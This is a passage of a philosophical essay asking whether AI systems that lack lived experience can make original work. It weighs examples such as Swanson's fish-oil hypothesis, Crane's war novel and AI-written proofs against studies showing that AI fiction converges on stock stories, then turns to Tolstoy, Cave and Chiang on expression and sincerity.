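When Xu and colleagues first gave models the questions from the Lancaster Norms, they kept getting the response that a model has no body and so can't experience a word by sensing or moving. They avoided this by replacing "do you experience" with "do human beings experience". After that change, a good answer required only knowledge about people. Feigl's Martian, who feels no grief but can predict everything mourners will say, could answer the reworded questions perfectly.

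The models' first response isn't good evidence that they feel nothing, either. Developers train assistants to describe themselves in certain ways, so a model would probably say that it has no body whether or not it felt anything. These models in fact have no bodies, but whether a system without a body can have phenomenal experience is a separate question, and their training text contains many confident answers on both sides.

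Low scores are equally weak evidence about whether a system has feelings. If its feelings were quite unlike human ones, it would have no particular reason to connect words as people do. Nagel's bat, if it could answer the questionnaire, would surely disagree with the volunteers about what can be experienced through hearing. Someone who grew up where mourners wear white might give unusual colour ratings for "sad" by the standards of students in Wisconsin, without feeling any less sad. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that GPT-4 sorted the same colour codes into different categories in Russian and in English, but this is not evidence that it sees colours in one language and not in the other.

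The experiment on internal features doesn't rely on what a model says about itself, and a functionalist such as David Lewis, who defined pain by its causal role, would consider those features the right place to look for feelings. But the experiment showed only a very small part of the role that an emotion plays in a person's life. Pain makes a person pull away, lose sleep and dread the dentist, whether or not anyone has asked about it. The feature in the Gemma model made words for emotions more common in a list, and a feature that merely tracked the topic of conversation could do that just as well.

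Psychologists use rating scores to find out how people's experiences are related to words. They assume that their human volunteers feel things, because the volunteers have bodies and brains like their own, and don't use the scores to test this. Two volunteers could give identical ratings for "lemon" even if lemons tasted quite different to them.

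## Original work made from other people's accounts

Much of what a language model learns from text about smells or grief is how they relate to other things. These relations are a poor substitute for feelings, but they can be good material for new work, because people seldom know how their own account relates to everyone else's. Suppose a harbour master logged every ship that came in, and a priest recorded every burial. A historian who wasn't there could read both records and discover something neither man noticed, that burials rose about two weeks after each ship arrived from a certain city.

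Her discovery suggests a reply to the argument from experience:

1. Accounts by different people often stand in relations that none of the authors noticed.
2. Someone who has only the accounts can find such a relation.
3. What she finds is new, and she hasn't copied it from anyone.
4. So a maker with only other people's accounts can produce original work, in the senses of newness and independence.

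The conclusion doesn't cover the third sense of originality, having a viewpoint of one's own. It is also only about what is possible, so a few good examples would be enough to establish it.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known example in 1986. In people with Raynaud's disease, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold, and the skin turns white and numb. Doctors had reported that these patients' blood was often unusually thick, that their platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) clumped too readily, and that their blood vessels narrowed too easily. Other researchers had reported that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump and vessels less likely to narrow.

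In 1987 Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on the blood changes in Raynaud's, and found no citations or other bibliographic clues linking the two groups. He had treated no patients and done no experiments. Anyone who knew both sets of findings could infer that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but he could find nobody who had published the idea. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge", since each half was in print but nobody had put them together.

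Swanson later reported in a letter to a journal that Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College had tried fish oil on 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes how they randomly assigned patients to take either 12 fish-oil capsules a day or olive oil, without patients or staff knowing who was getting which. They concluded that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the start of an attack, but the benefit appeared only in people with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease. The trial was small, and doctors still rely mainly on warm gloves and drugs that widen the blood vessels, but Swanson's idea was worth testing and seems to have been partly right.

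Swanson had presumably had cold hands himself, but his reasoning didn't depend on it, and someone who had never felt cold could follow every step. His case therefore strongly supports the synthesis argument, although his hypothesis was about what happens in the blood rather than what an attack of Raynaud's is like.

### A war novel by a man who had never seen a battle

Stephen Crane wrote about war, a subject people usually think a writer has to have lived through. He was born in 1871, six years after the American Civil War ended, and had not seen a battle when he wrote his novel about it, *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895). Its hero, a young private named Henry Fleming, panics and runs away. A fleeing soldier from his own side hits him on the head with a rifle, and when Henry returns to his regiment, his friends mistake the injury for a bullet wound.

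Crane read the recollections of officers that the *Century* magazine had published in the 1880s. One of his schoolteachers had served in the war, and he probably also listened to veterans in Port Jervis, the New York town where he had spent part of his childhood. He never names the battle in the novel, but scholars have matched its movements to Chancellorsville, in 1863. His friend Corwin Linson, a painter, remembered him complaining that the men in the magazine told what they did but not how they felt, and were as "emotionless as rocks". Crane had to get the feelings from somewhere else, and he later said he believed he had got his sense of the rage of conflict on the football field.

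Many readers assumed that Crane was a veteran. One old colonel even claimed to have been with him at Antietam, a battle fought nine years before Crane was born. General Alexander McClurg, who had fought at Chickamauga, called the book a "vicious satire" on American soldiers, but he objected more to its unheroic hero than to factual mistakes. In 1897 Crane went to Greece as a war correspondent, saw real fighting, and told friends that his book was all right.

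*The Red Badge of Courage* shows that a writer can make original work about an experience she hasn't had. But Crane had been frightened and angry in other settings, such as the football field, so he had what Cath calls silver knowledge of war, which comes from relevantly similar experiences. His novel therefore doesn't refute the weaker claim that a writer must have felt something of the kind. A language model has read far more about war than Crane did, including many veterans' detailed descriptions of their feelings, but it has no similar experiences of its own to draw on.

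### Emerson and Eliot on what writers inherit

Ralph Waldo Emerson thought that all writers depend on others. In his 1868 essay "Quotation and Originality", he argued that people borrow their language, laws and religion as well as their stories: "By necessity, by proclivity, and by delight, we all quote." In his view even "the originals are not original", and we would find that they had models if we knew their history, whereas Edward Young had divided writers into originals and imitators. Emerson ranked the first person to quote a good sentence just below the person who wrote it, since noticing what is worth repeating also takes talent.

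Yet Emerson thought originality involved more than borrowing. He defined it as being oneself and "reporting accurately what we see and are". A defender of the argument from experience could accept that definition.

In "Tradition and the Individual Talent" (1919), the poet T. S. Eliot wrote that the most individual parts of a poet's work may be those where the influence of dead poets is strongest. He thought a poet had to work hard to acquire this inheritance but didn't need enormous learning. Shakespeare, in his view, got more essential history from Plutarch than most people could get from the whole British Museum. Eliot compared the poet's mind to a piece of platinum that makes two gases combine into an acid while remaining unchanged. The acid contains no trace of platinum, and he thought a good poem need contain no trace of the poet's personal life. He also thought that emotions a poet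 has never experienced can serve as well as familiar ones.

Langland-Hassan answers the complaint that AI art is derivative with another of Eliot's remarks, that "mature poets steal". Eliot added that good poets turn what they take into something better, or at least different. Without that addition, the remark would excuse plagiarism.

Eliot supports the case for AI poetry less than he seems to. He called poetry an escape from emotion, but added that only people who have emotions know what it means to want to escape from them. He and Emerson were both describing people, who had lives of their own whether or not they put them into their work. Their essays are therefore good evidence that a writer can borrow and still be original, but not that borrowing alone is enough.

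### Mathematical proofs from 2026

AI systems offer a more direct test in mathematics, which they learn largely from what people have written. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

Suppose you draw *n* dots on a sheet of paper and want as many pairs as possible to be exactly one inch apart. In a square grid with one-inch spacing, each dot away from the edge has four partners at that distance. Erdős saw that you can get more pairs by choosing a different distance in the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance is one inch. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a dot in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 inches. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives that dot 16 partners at one inch instead of four. Larger grids contain distances that repeat even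 more often, so the number of partners per dot grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of partners does grow as a fixed power of *n*. The Decoder reports the mathematician Will Sawin's estimate that the gain is roughly one per cent more pairs each time the number of dots doubles. Even this small gain matters because the conjecture allowed almost none.

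The new idea was to change the number system. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain that mathematicians can treat each dot in a square grid as a number, *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. How often a distance repeats then depends on how such numbers factorise. Many other number systems behave similarly, and each has a degree, which is how many whole numbers it takes to specify a member. The square grid's system has degree 2. Erdős kept to that system and used more and more prime numbers to make his distances repeat, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and moved through an endless sequence of systems of increasing degree. A system of degree 100 gives a kind of grid in 100 dimensions. The model took a limited region of each grid and flattened it onto the plane in a way that kept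 a great many pairs of dots exactly one unit apart.

Most of the ideas the model used were already in print. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had found how to construct suitable infinite sequences of number systems, which others had since used to design codes and pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had published a counting argument much like one of the model's steps. But these were works of number theory, and most people who studied problems about dots on paper didn't know them well.

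Even people who did know them had reasons to look elsewhere. Sawin points out that replacing the square grid with any other single system and taking larger and larger pieces of it only gives Erdős's result again, so there is no sign that changing the system helps. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the degree increase, but he found the idea scary and knew that it often doesn't work out. Most others had probably been trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it.

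The result is therefore much like Swanson's, but it connects discrete geometry and number theory instead of two medical literatures. Nobody had published the answer, so the model can't have copied it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second AI system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that found the same central construction without internet access. Its developers chose the problem after OpenAI's success, which makes the result less impressive, but it suggests that other systems could find the connection too.

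Two more famous results followed in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version of the hypothesis in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number *x* above 1 had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, one would expect a certain number of primes up to any point. The hypothesis is that the actual number stays very close to that. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four checks of the whole proof, one using a separately written checking program, found no errors.

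Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more terms. The minus signs in the determinant make shortcuts possible, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs use an elaborate kind of compression followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

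These results are strong evidence that a maker can do original work in a field it knows mostly from other people's writing. The test is imperfect because models also practise on mathematics problems during training, which gives them some interactive experience of the subject. Alpöge also contributed his own ideas to the Riemann proof.

Mathematics is a much weaker test of whether accounts are enough for original work about life. Readers can gain first-hand knowledge of a theorem by following its proof, but an author can't pass on knowledge of famine this way, as Faulkner argued about combat. Lean can also show a model exactly which step of a proof has failed, while no similar tool can find the false line in a poem about hunger.

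### Combining and inventing

Some critics think that combining other people's ideas is not invention. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang likened ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that has lost the fine detail. He argued that a blurry copy of unoriginal work is a bad starting point for original work. Langland-Hassan replies that a blurry copy couldn't solve puzzles that were not in the original.

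*On the Creativity of AI Agents* distinguishes between interpolation, which looks between known examples, extrapolation, which looks beyond them, and hyperpolation, which changes the dimensions that define a field. The paper accepts that AI agents can interpolate and extrapolate but denies that they can hyperpolate. It gives a new non-Euclidean geometry as an example of hyperpolation.

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is at least a step in that direction, since it replaced the plane's familiar grid with grids in more and more dimensions. Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who checked it, thinks it changed the paradigm quite a bit, although he also found it a very human proof. Timothy Gowers was more cautious. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty roughly by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, and he suspects that this one needs only a few, beginning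 with "look for a counterexample". He said he was relieved that the model had refuted the conjecture rather than proved it, because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea.

A stronger candidate for invention is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, it is extremely hard for a computer to get even slightly closer to the best answer than current methods do. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a redundant way of writing information so that a few spot checks will reveal errors. Specialists would have expected one of two other codes. Moshkovitz was giving a first reaction, and she found the paper horribly written, but she knows the field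 well enough to recognise an old code presented in a new form.

Invention may not deserve more credit than combination. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Terence Tao as saying that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. The proof of the hypothesis is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet say how much of each it contains. Its central argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. But the synthesis argument requires only that the result be new and not copied, and a good combination can be both.

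### What authors leave out

Accounts also have gaps, because people rarely write down what they take for granted. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. The design was in print, but all the laboratories that succeeded had also been in contact with people who had already built one. Nobody had thought some of the necessary details worth mentioning, such as how short a certain wire had to be.

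Reading more accounts can fill some of these gaps. A soldier who has lived in a camp for a year may not mention the smell, but a visitor will. Comparing accounts helps less with details that everybody leaves out. Hardly anyone describes how they shift their weight when they stand up, for example, which may help explain the language models' poor ratings of movement. Crane could use his own feelings to fill the gap in the officers' recollections, but a model can only look for an account by someone who said more.

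So a writer who relies on accounts tends to be weakest on the most ordinary parts of life. That is a serious handicap for a novelist, but she can still make something new out of what people do report. What people take for granted can also be wrong. Mathematicians assumed Erdős was right about the dots, but Shankar says that most of the model's recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample.

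### Depending on witnesses

In a 1917 essay later included in *The Aims of Education*, the English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained about scholars who learn everything from other scholars. "The second-handedness of the learned world is the secret of its mediocrity", he wrote. He thought it was tame because it had "never been scared by facts".

Whitehead was right that synthesis can't supply its own material. Swanson's hypothesis had to start with the people who had measured patients' blood, just as Fricker's chains of testimony have to start with witnesses. Someone then had to test it by giving patients fish oil and seeing how they coped with cold.

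Language models can get worse when they learn only from other models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on human text, a second on the first one's output, and so on. When they gave the ninth-generation model a passage about medieval church architecture, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Unusual material disappeared first, and errors built up from one model to the next. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models didn't collapse in this way if each generation also trained on the original human text. Developers can also use a model's output safely if they filter it with something other than the model, such as a proof checker.

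None of this makes a particular synthesis unoriginal. The historian depended completely on the harbour master and the priest, but it would be odd to credit either of them with a discovery that neither made. Kronfeldner's test is whether a work is partly independent of an *original*, and neither man's book was an original from which she could have copied her discovery. She does lack self-sufficiency, since she couldn't have done her work without witnesses, but the same is true of every historian.

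People whose work a model relies on do deserve credit. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the mathematicians who studied the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, complains that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work. If a human author had left it out, she says, mathematicians would assume that the author hadn't known about it and had reached the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model that is in some sense "familiar" with all of it. Her colleague Victor Wang wonders whether people who share their papers freely online meant them to help AI companies produce headline results. These complaints about credit are fair, and they may mean that the model's individual steps were less independent than they looked, but the earlier papers did not contain a solution to Erdős's problem.

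Whitehead's complaint is more convincing about a whole culture than about a single work. If everyone stopped observing and only compared old accounts, they would have enough work for a long time, since a million articles form about 500 billion pairs. Some of those pairs would probably be as good as the one linking fish oil to Raynaud's. But none could describe a disease that first appeared the following year, because nobody had caught it when the accounts were written.

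## Why AI writing tends towards sameness

If having no life to draw on is a handicap for a writer, it should show in language models' writing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models, each from a different developer, for 20,000 stories without specifying what should be in them. Just over half of the stories contain a lighthouse, and more than a quarter have a character called Elias. At least one of eleven words, including "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian", appears in 88.3% of them.

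### How alike the writing is

People who borrow ideas from AI can also write more alike. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for either one idea or up to five. A separate group of 600 readers, who didn't know which writers had had help, rated stories as 5.4% more novel when the writer could ask for one idea and 8.1% more novel when the writer could ask for five. But the stories in both AI groups were also more similar to one another, by about a tenth of the range of similarity among stories written alone. Each reader saw only six stories, so a plot could seem new even if several other writers had received much the same idea.

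*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models without human partners. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models repeatedly said that time is a river.

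These scores are less striking when compared with a fair baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. In a new test of 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, but nobody knows how often they would make it when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting answers from people online, but they suspected that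 most of those answers had come from AI.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared models' stories with people's. They took 44 prompts from an online writing forum, along with the stories people had posted in reply, and had ten models write from the same prompts. A program then compared one story with two others and chose the one with the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a person and the other two were by another person and a model, the program chose the person's only 30.8% of the time. For most models, it matched a story with another by the same model 80% to 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the leading models converge on a "mean" narrative. A typical story can be closer to many human stories than those stories are to one another.

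Longer stories show the same pattern. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with stories that five models wrote from the same premises, at an average of nearly 5,000 words. It looked at choices about plot, character and time rather than style. The models tended to spell out their themes and keep to one tidy plot, while the human authors moved around in time more and left their heroes' choices more morally ambiguous. On a scale of how rare a story's combination of choices was, the human stories averaged 0.71 and the AI stories 0.49.

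Most of these studies compare repeated attempts by one model with single stories by many people. The comparison is a little unfair, since anyone who wrote a thousand stories would repeat herself too. But this doesn't explain why models from rival companies produce similar writing.

### Two explanations

People write differently partly because they have had different lives. Language models have had no lives, and they are all trained on much the same text. One explanation for their sameness, the *experience explanation*, is that a model has no particular life to write from, so it writes from the average of everyone's. Another, the *training explanation*, is that a model trained only to predict text can write in many ways, but developers narrow that range by training it further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and tasks.

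If the experience explanation is right, the sameness should appear as soon as the model has learned to predict text. Its stories should be full of whatever is common in human stories, and further training on text should make little difference. If the training explanation is right, the model's writing should be more varied before the later training than after it, and different training should produce different results.

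Even in theory, it is hard to see why a lack of experience would make an AI's writing uniform, because predicting text is different from averaging it. If 3% of the stories people write take place at sea, then a perfect predictor, left to write freely, will set about 3% of its own stories at sea. It will write like one person after another, so its stories as a whole will be as varied as the ones people write. Having no life of its own might make it inconsistent from one story to the next.

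### The same model before and after later training

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one open model, OLMo 32B, through its training. They cut 3,023 *New Yorker* stories off partway through and had the model finish them at each of four stages. The table compares the model's endings with the original authors' endings.

| Stage of training | Variety of style across stories (human authors = 1) | Variety among five endings to the same story (first stage = 1) | Unevenness in how the theme moves, compared with human authors |
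|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 6.03 | 1 | 8% lower |
| After example answers | 0.84 | 0.83 | 15% lower |
| After preference training | 0.49 | about 0.4 | 22% lower |
| After tasks with checkable answers | 0.52 | about 0.4 | 22% lower |

The model's range of styles was six times as wide as the human authors' at the first stage and about half as wide at the last. Conflict was the main emotion in about 47% of the model's sentences at the first stage and 7.5% at the last, compared with about 20% of the human authors' sentences. Before the later training, then, the model was more varied and more dramatic than the human authors, which is roughly what one would expect of a writer that had picked up everyone's habits without developing its own.

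Ratings explain only part of the sameness in these results. The range of styles fell most when developers trained the model on example answers, before it learned from anyone's preferences, though part of that fall may be due to a change in how the researchers gave it the stories. Preference training did the most to make the model's five endings to the same story alike. The experience explanation may also account for some of the sameness, because the last column shows that the model's themes moved a little more evenly than the human authors' from the start.

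Li and colleagues argue that the later training did not simply make the model more professional, even though editors also cut melodrama and smooth out prose. *The New Yorker* is professionally edited, and the model ended up further from its stories than from amateur fiction. The researchers also had the model continue stories from two collections of non-professional writing. The human styles in these differed sharply from *The New Yorker*'s, but the fully trained model wrote in nearly the same style whichever it was continuing.

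The lighthouses are also hard to explain as an average. "Elias" is about 900 times as common in Hamilton and Mimno's AI stories as in contemporary novels. The data from OLMo's later training are public, and only about 4% of the stories in them contain any of the eleven words, though the share rises from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content pushes them towards the safest stories in their training data. They haven't tested this, and nobody has fully explained how so few stories could have so large an effect.

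Some of the narrowing occurs outside stories. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that models choose less randomly after the later training. They favour 7 when asked for a random number, and they become almost completely predictable in some situations in games such as rock-paper-scissors. Picking a number doesn't require life experience, so a lack of experience can't be the reason.

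The wording of a request can affect how often models repeat the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable metaphors fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. Thennal D K and Hatzel had less success with plots, which stayed much the same when they told models what to avoid or made the models' word choice more random. Polyak and Balkhyoor, in *Before the Prompt*, suggest a third source of sameness. People who have to type a request may settle too early on an idea that is easy to put into words, so their work becomes similar before the model has written anything. This hypothesis is plausible, but they have no data for it yet.

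### Sensory detail

*The Zero Body Problem* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) measured sensory language in stories by people and by 19 models, using the kind of word ratings that psychologists collect from volunteers. Every model differed from people on at least ten of the twelve measures. Google's Gemini models used more sensory language than people did on most measures, while most Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less. None of these models has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why they differ from each other. Hicke and colleagues conclude that models may avoid sensory language "because we asked them not to". In a widely used set of human preferences, the answers people rejected contained more language about sight, touch and most kinds of movement than the ones they chose.

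The idea that AI writing is alike because models lack first-hand experience is best supported by how they write about movement. Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, gave four models the first sentences of 1,000 works of English fiction and 1,000 of German. In one of these, Frank Norris's *McTeague*, the hero walks from a coffee-joint to a saloon for a pitcher of beer, then to his office, where he takes off his shoes and falls asleep. In GPT-4.1's version, he stays at the table, turning a fork over in his hands under a "sullen" sky. In English openings, about 47% of GPT-4.1's sentences conveyed mood or atmosphere, compared with 19% of the human writers'. The other three models wrote fewer sentences about characters moving around and using things than people did.

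This fits the finding that models are poor at rating words for movement. But GPT-4.1 wrote about as much action as the human authors, and in German most of the models used no more atmosphere than people did. Models lack a body whichever language they write in, so that can't explain why the results differ between German and English. The human authors wrote between 1780 and 1940, so some of the difference between their writing and the models' may come from comparing old fiction with new.

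### Models trained on a single author

The experience explanation also implies that giving models more text won't stop their writing from being generic. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, although they were studying copyright. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate fifty celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, in passages of up to 450 words. Three models were given the same instructions, which contained twenty extracts from the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. When the writers judged pairs of each other's and the models' passages, without knowing which were by AI, they strongly preferred the human ones.

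The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of thirty of the authors, making a separate model for each. The experts now chose the AI passages about 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for likeness to the author. General readers preferred them by a wider margin. An AI-text detector had caught 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones, which had lost many of the usual clichés. The new passages also shared little wording with the authors' own versions. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that learning they had preferred AI writing made the expert writers less confident in their own taste.

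A lack of experience can't by itself explain why either model's writing changed, because that lack was constant. The only change to GPT-4o between the two comparisons was training on more text. If a lack of experience had made its earlier passages weak, the later ones should have been weak too. OLMo's writing became less varied after its later training, but it had no more experience before that training than after it.

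But the fine-tuning results leave much unexplained. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured quality, not variety, and a model trained on one novelist may repeat her habits as much as other models repeat stock images such as lighthouses. The researchers' instructions also specified what should happen, so the models never had to choose what was worth writing about, which is presumably where lived experience would help most. Improving the prose may not improve the plots either. When Russell and colleagues tested AI stories that had been edited for style, a program could still recognise them by their narrative choices about as easily as before.

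A defender of the argument from experience can also reply that a distinctive voice is still borrowed if it imitates another writer's, as in the imitation Dickinson poem. That is right, but the human writers in the experiment were borrowing a voice too, and their own lives didn't give them the advantage. The defender is also no longer claiming that a maker without experience must write like everyone else, only that it must borrow another person's voice to write distinctively.

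### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary training and personal history separately. Researchers could make many copies of a model trained only to predict text. Half would get the usual further training, and half would get a version that also rewards a copy for good answers that differ from its previous ones. Within each half, some copies would spend months acting in a simulated town, each encountering different events and learning from the results, while the others would have no such history. Every copy would then write several stories on subjects unrelated to the town. A group of people would do the same, under supervision and without AI.

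If the training explanation is right, rewarding variety should make the stories more varied even among copies with no history. If the experience explanation is right, copies that had acted in the town should differ from one another more than copies that hadn't, whichever training they received. This comparison would test only interactive experience, since researchers don't know how to give a model felt experience or withhold it.

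The researchers could add another group, in which each copy reads the complete record of what happened to one of the copies in the town and so has the same history at second hand. If this group's stories were as distinctive as those of the copies in the town, then a writer may need a particular life to draw on, but not necessarily their own.

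## Whether a work must be backed by the life it describes

If a model learned, from a record of someone else's life, to write stories as distinctive as that person's own, some readers would still call the stories hollow. They would accept that the stories were new and well made, but object that their maker had not lived what they describe. These readers want a work to be connected to its maker's life, as Jefferson did when he wanted a sonnet to come from emotions felt. Better training can't answer their objection, because it doesn't depend on what the maker knows.

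### Art as the expression of feeling

Leo Tolstoy gave the best-known defence of this demand in *What Is Art?* (1897). In his view, an artist who has felt an emotion makes a work in order to "infect" other people with it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI-art isn't art* quotes him at length on what he called counterfeits, which talented people produce by borrowing and imitating without feeling anything. Tolstoy blamed art schools, because they could teach only how other artists had transmitted their feelings, which is roughly what a language model learns about grief.

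Tolstoy required artists to have felt the emotion they convey, but not to have lived through the events they describe. In his main example, a boy who has met a wolf tells the story so that his listeners feel the fear he felt. Tolstoy added that the story would still be art if the boy had never seen a wolf but had often been afraid of one, and had made up the meeting to share his fear. By this standard, nearly every novelist can make art, but a maker that has felt nothing can't.

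The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood understood expression differently. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), he described a person who is stirred by an emotion but doesn't yet know what it is. She finds out by putting it into words, so she can't plan the poem in advance. Someone who decides beforehand to make an audience weep, and then picks the means, is practising a craft. Collingwood would have called Tolstoy's infection a craft, and would probably have said the same of a model whose training rewarded whatever readers liked.

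Both theories have trouble explaining how a cheerful composer can write a sad funeral march. The philosopher O. K. Bouwsma remarked that sadness belongs to music as redness belongs to an apple, and not as a burp belongs to cider. Listeners hear it in the notes without knowing anything about the composer's mood, as Hofstadter did with EMI's mazurka. Tolstoy could reply that the mazurka is a good counterfeit, but he would then have to explain, without appealing to anything in the sound, what is wrong with a counterfeit that moves people just as much.

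### Suffering, intention and consciousness

A fan sent the Australian songwriter Nick Cave a song that ChatGPT had written in his style. Cave replied in *Issue #218 / January 2023* of The Red Hand Files that the song "sucks", and that even a song indistinguishable from an original would be "a kind of burlesque". He wrote that songs arise out of suffering, whereas ChatGPT "has been nowhere, it has endured nothing".

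Cave used "suffering" mainly to mean the struggle to write the song. Mouriquand (2024), in *Nick Cave on the 'unbelievably disturbing' impact of AI in music*, quotes Cave's later complaint that AI skips this struggle and goes "straight to the commodity". So Cave's view depends less on biography than it seems to. His song "Tupelo" combines a storm in Mississippi, which John Lee Hooker had already sung about, with the birth of Elvis Presley in 1935. Cave was born in Australia in 1957, so he knew about all of this second-hand.

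For the fortieth anniversary of Nick Cave's song "Tupelo", the film-maker Andrew Dominik used AI to animate old photographs and set them to the song. Cave had to be talked into watching the film. In The Red Hand Files' *Issue #332 / July 2025*, he called it "soulful, moving, and entirely original" and said that his view of AI as an artistic device had softened, though he still had serious reservations about writers using language models. These opinions are compatible if he wants a person to have struggled with the work, since Dominik decided what to do with the photographs. But his praise for the film is inconsistent with the view that any use of AI makes a work hollow.

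Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, gives intention the role that Cave gives to struggle. He thinks art results from a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. He makes an exception for the director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to get the twenty he exhibited. In a later talk at TU Dresden, he called art "a concentrated form of intention". Counting choices is a good way to show how little credit the person writing the prompt deserves, but it is less useful for judging what the model contributes. Chiang says the model fills in the remaining choices by averaging other writers' choices or copying one writer's style, but a model trained only to predict text doesn't write like an average.

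Chiang's better argument is about sincerity. "I'm sorry" is one of the least original things anyone can say, but that doesn't matter if the speaker means it. Google withdrew an advertisement in which a father had its AI write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. Chiang points out that nobody would have expected the girl's own letter to be eloquent, but it would have been heartfelt. He thinks art is similar, and that a work is new partly because it derives from its maker's "unique life experience". He concludes that ChatGPT can't mean what it writes, because it "feels nothing and desires nothing".

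Chiang uses "new" to mean that a work expresses its maker's own viewpoint, since he allows that the work may resemble many earlier ones. He is right about apologies, because an apology that nobody means is worthless. But when a character in a novel apologizes, the author isn't apologizing. Readers want to know whether the character means it, and the novelist may despise the character.

IAI's *There's no such thing as AI art* objects that a human artist "stakes something on each decision", while an AI stakes nothing. Having something at stake probably makes writers more careful. But readers of an anonymous ballad don't know what its author risked, and few find it empty for that reason.

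In *AI-art isn't art*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that AI pictures aren't art because no conscious mind meant anything by them. He compares them to the rocks in a Japanese museum that happen to look like faces, which were shaped by wind and water. He sees art as a message from one mind to another, like the prehistoric hand paintings in Chauvet cave, which he reads as "I was here". He also points out that people prefer an original da Vinci to a perfect forgery, so they already care about properties they can't see.

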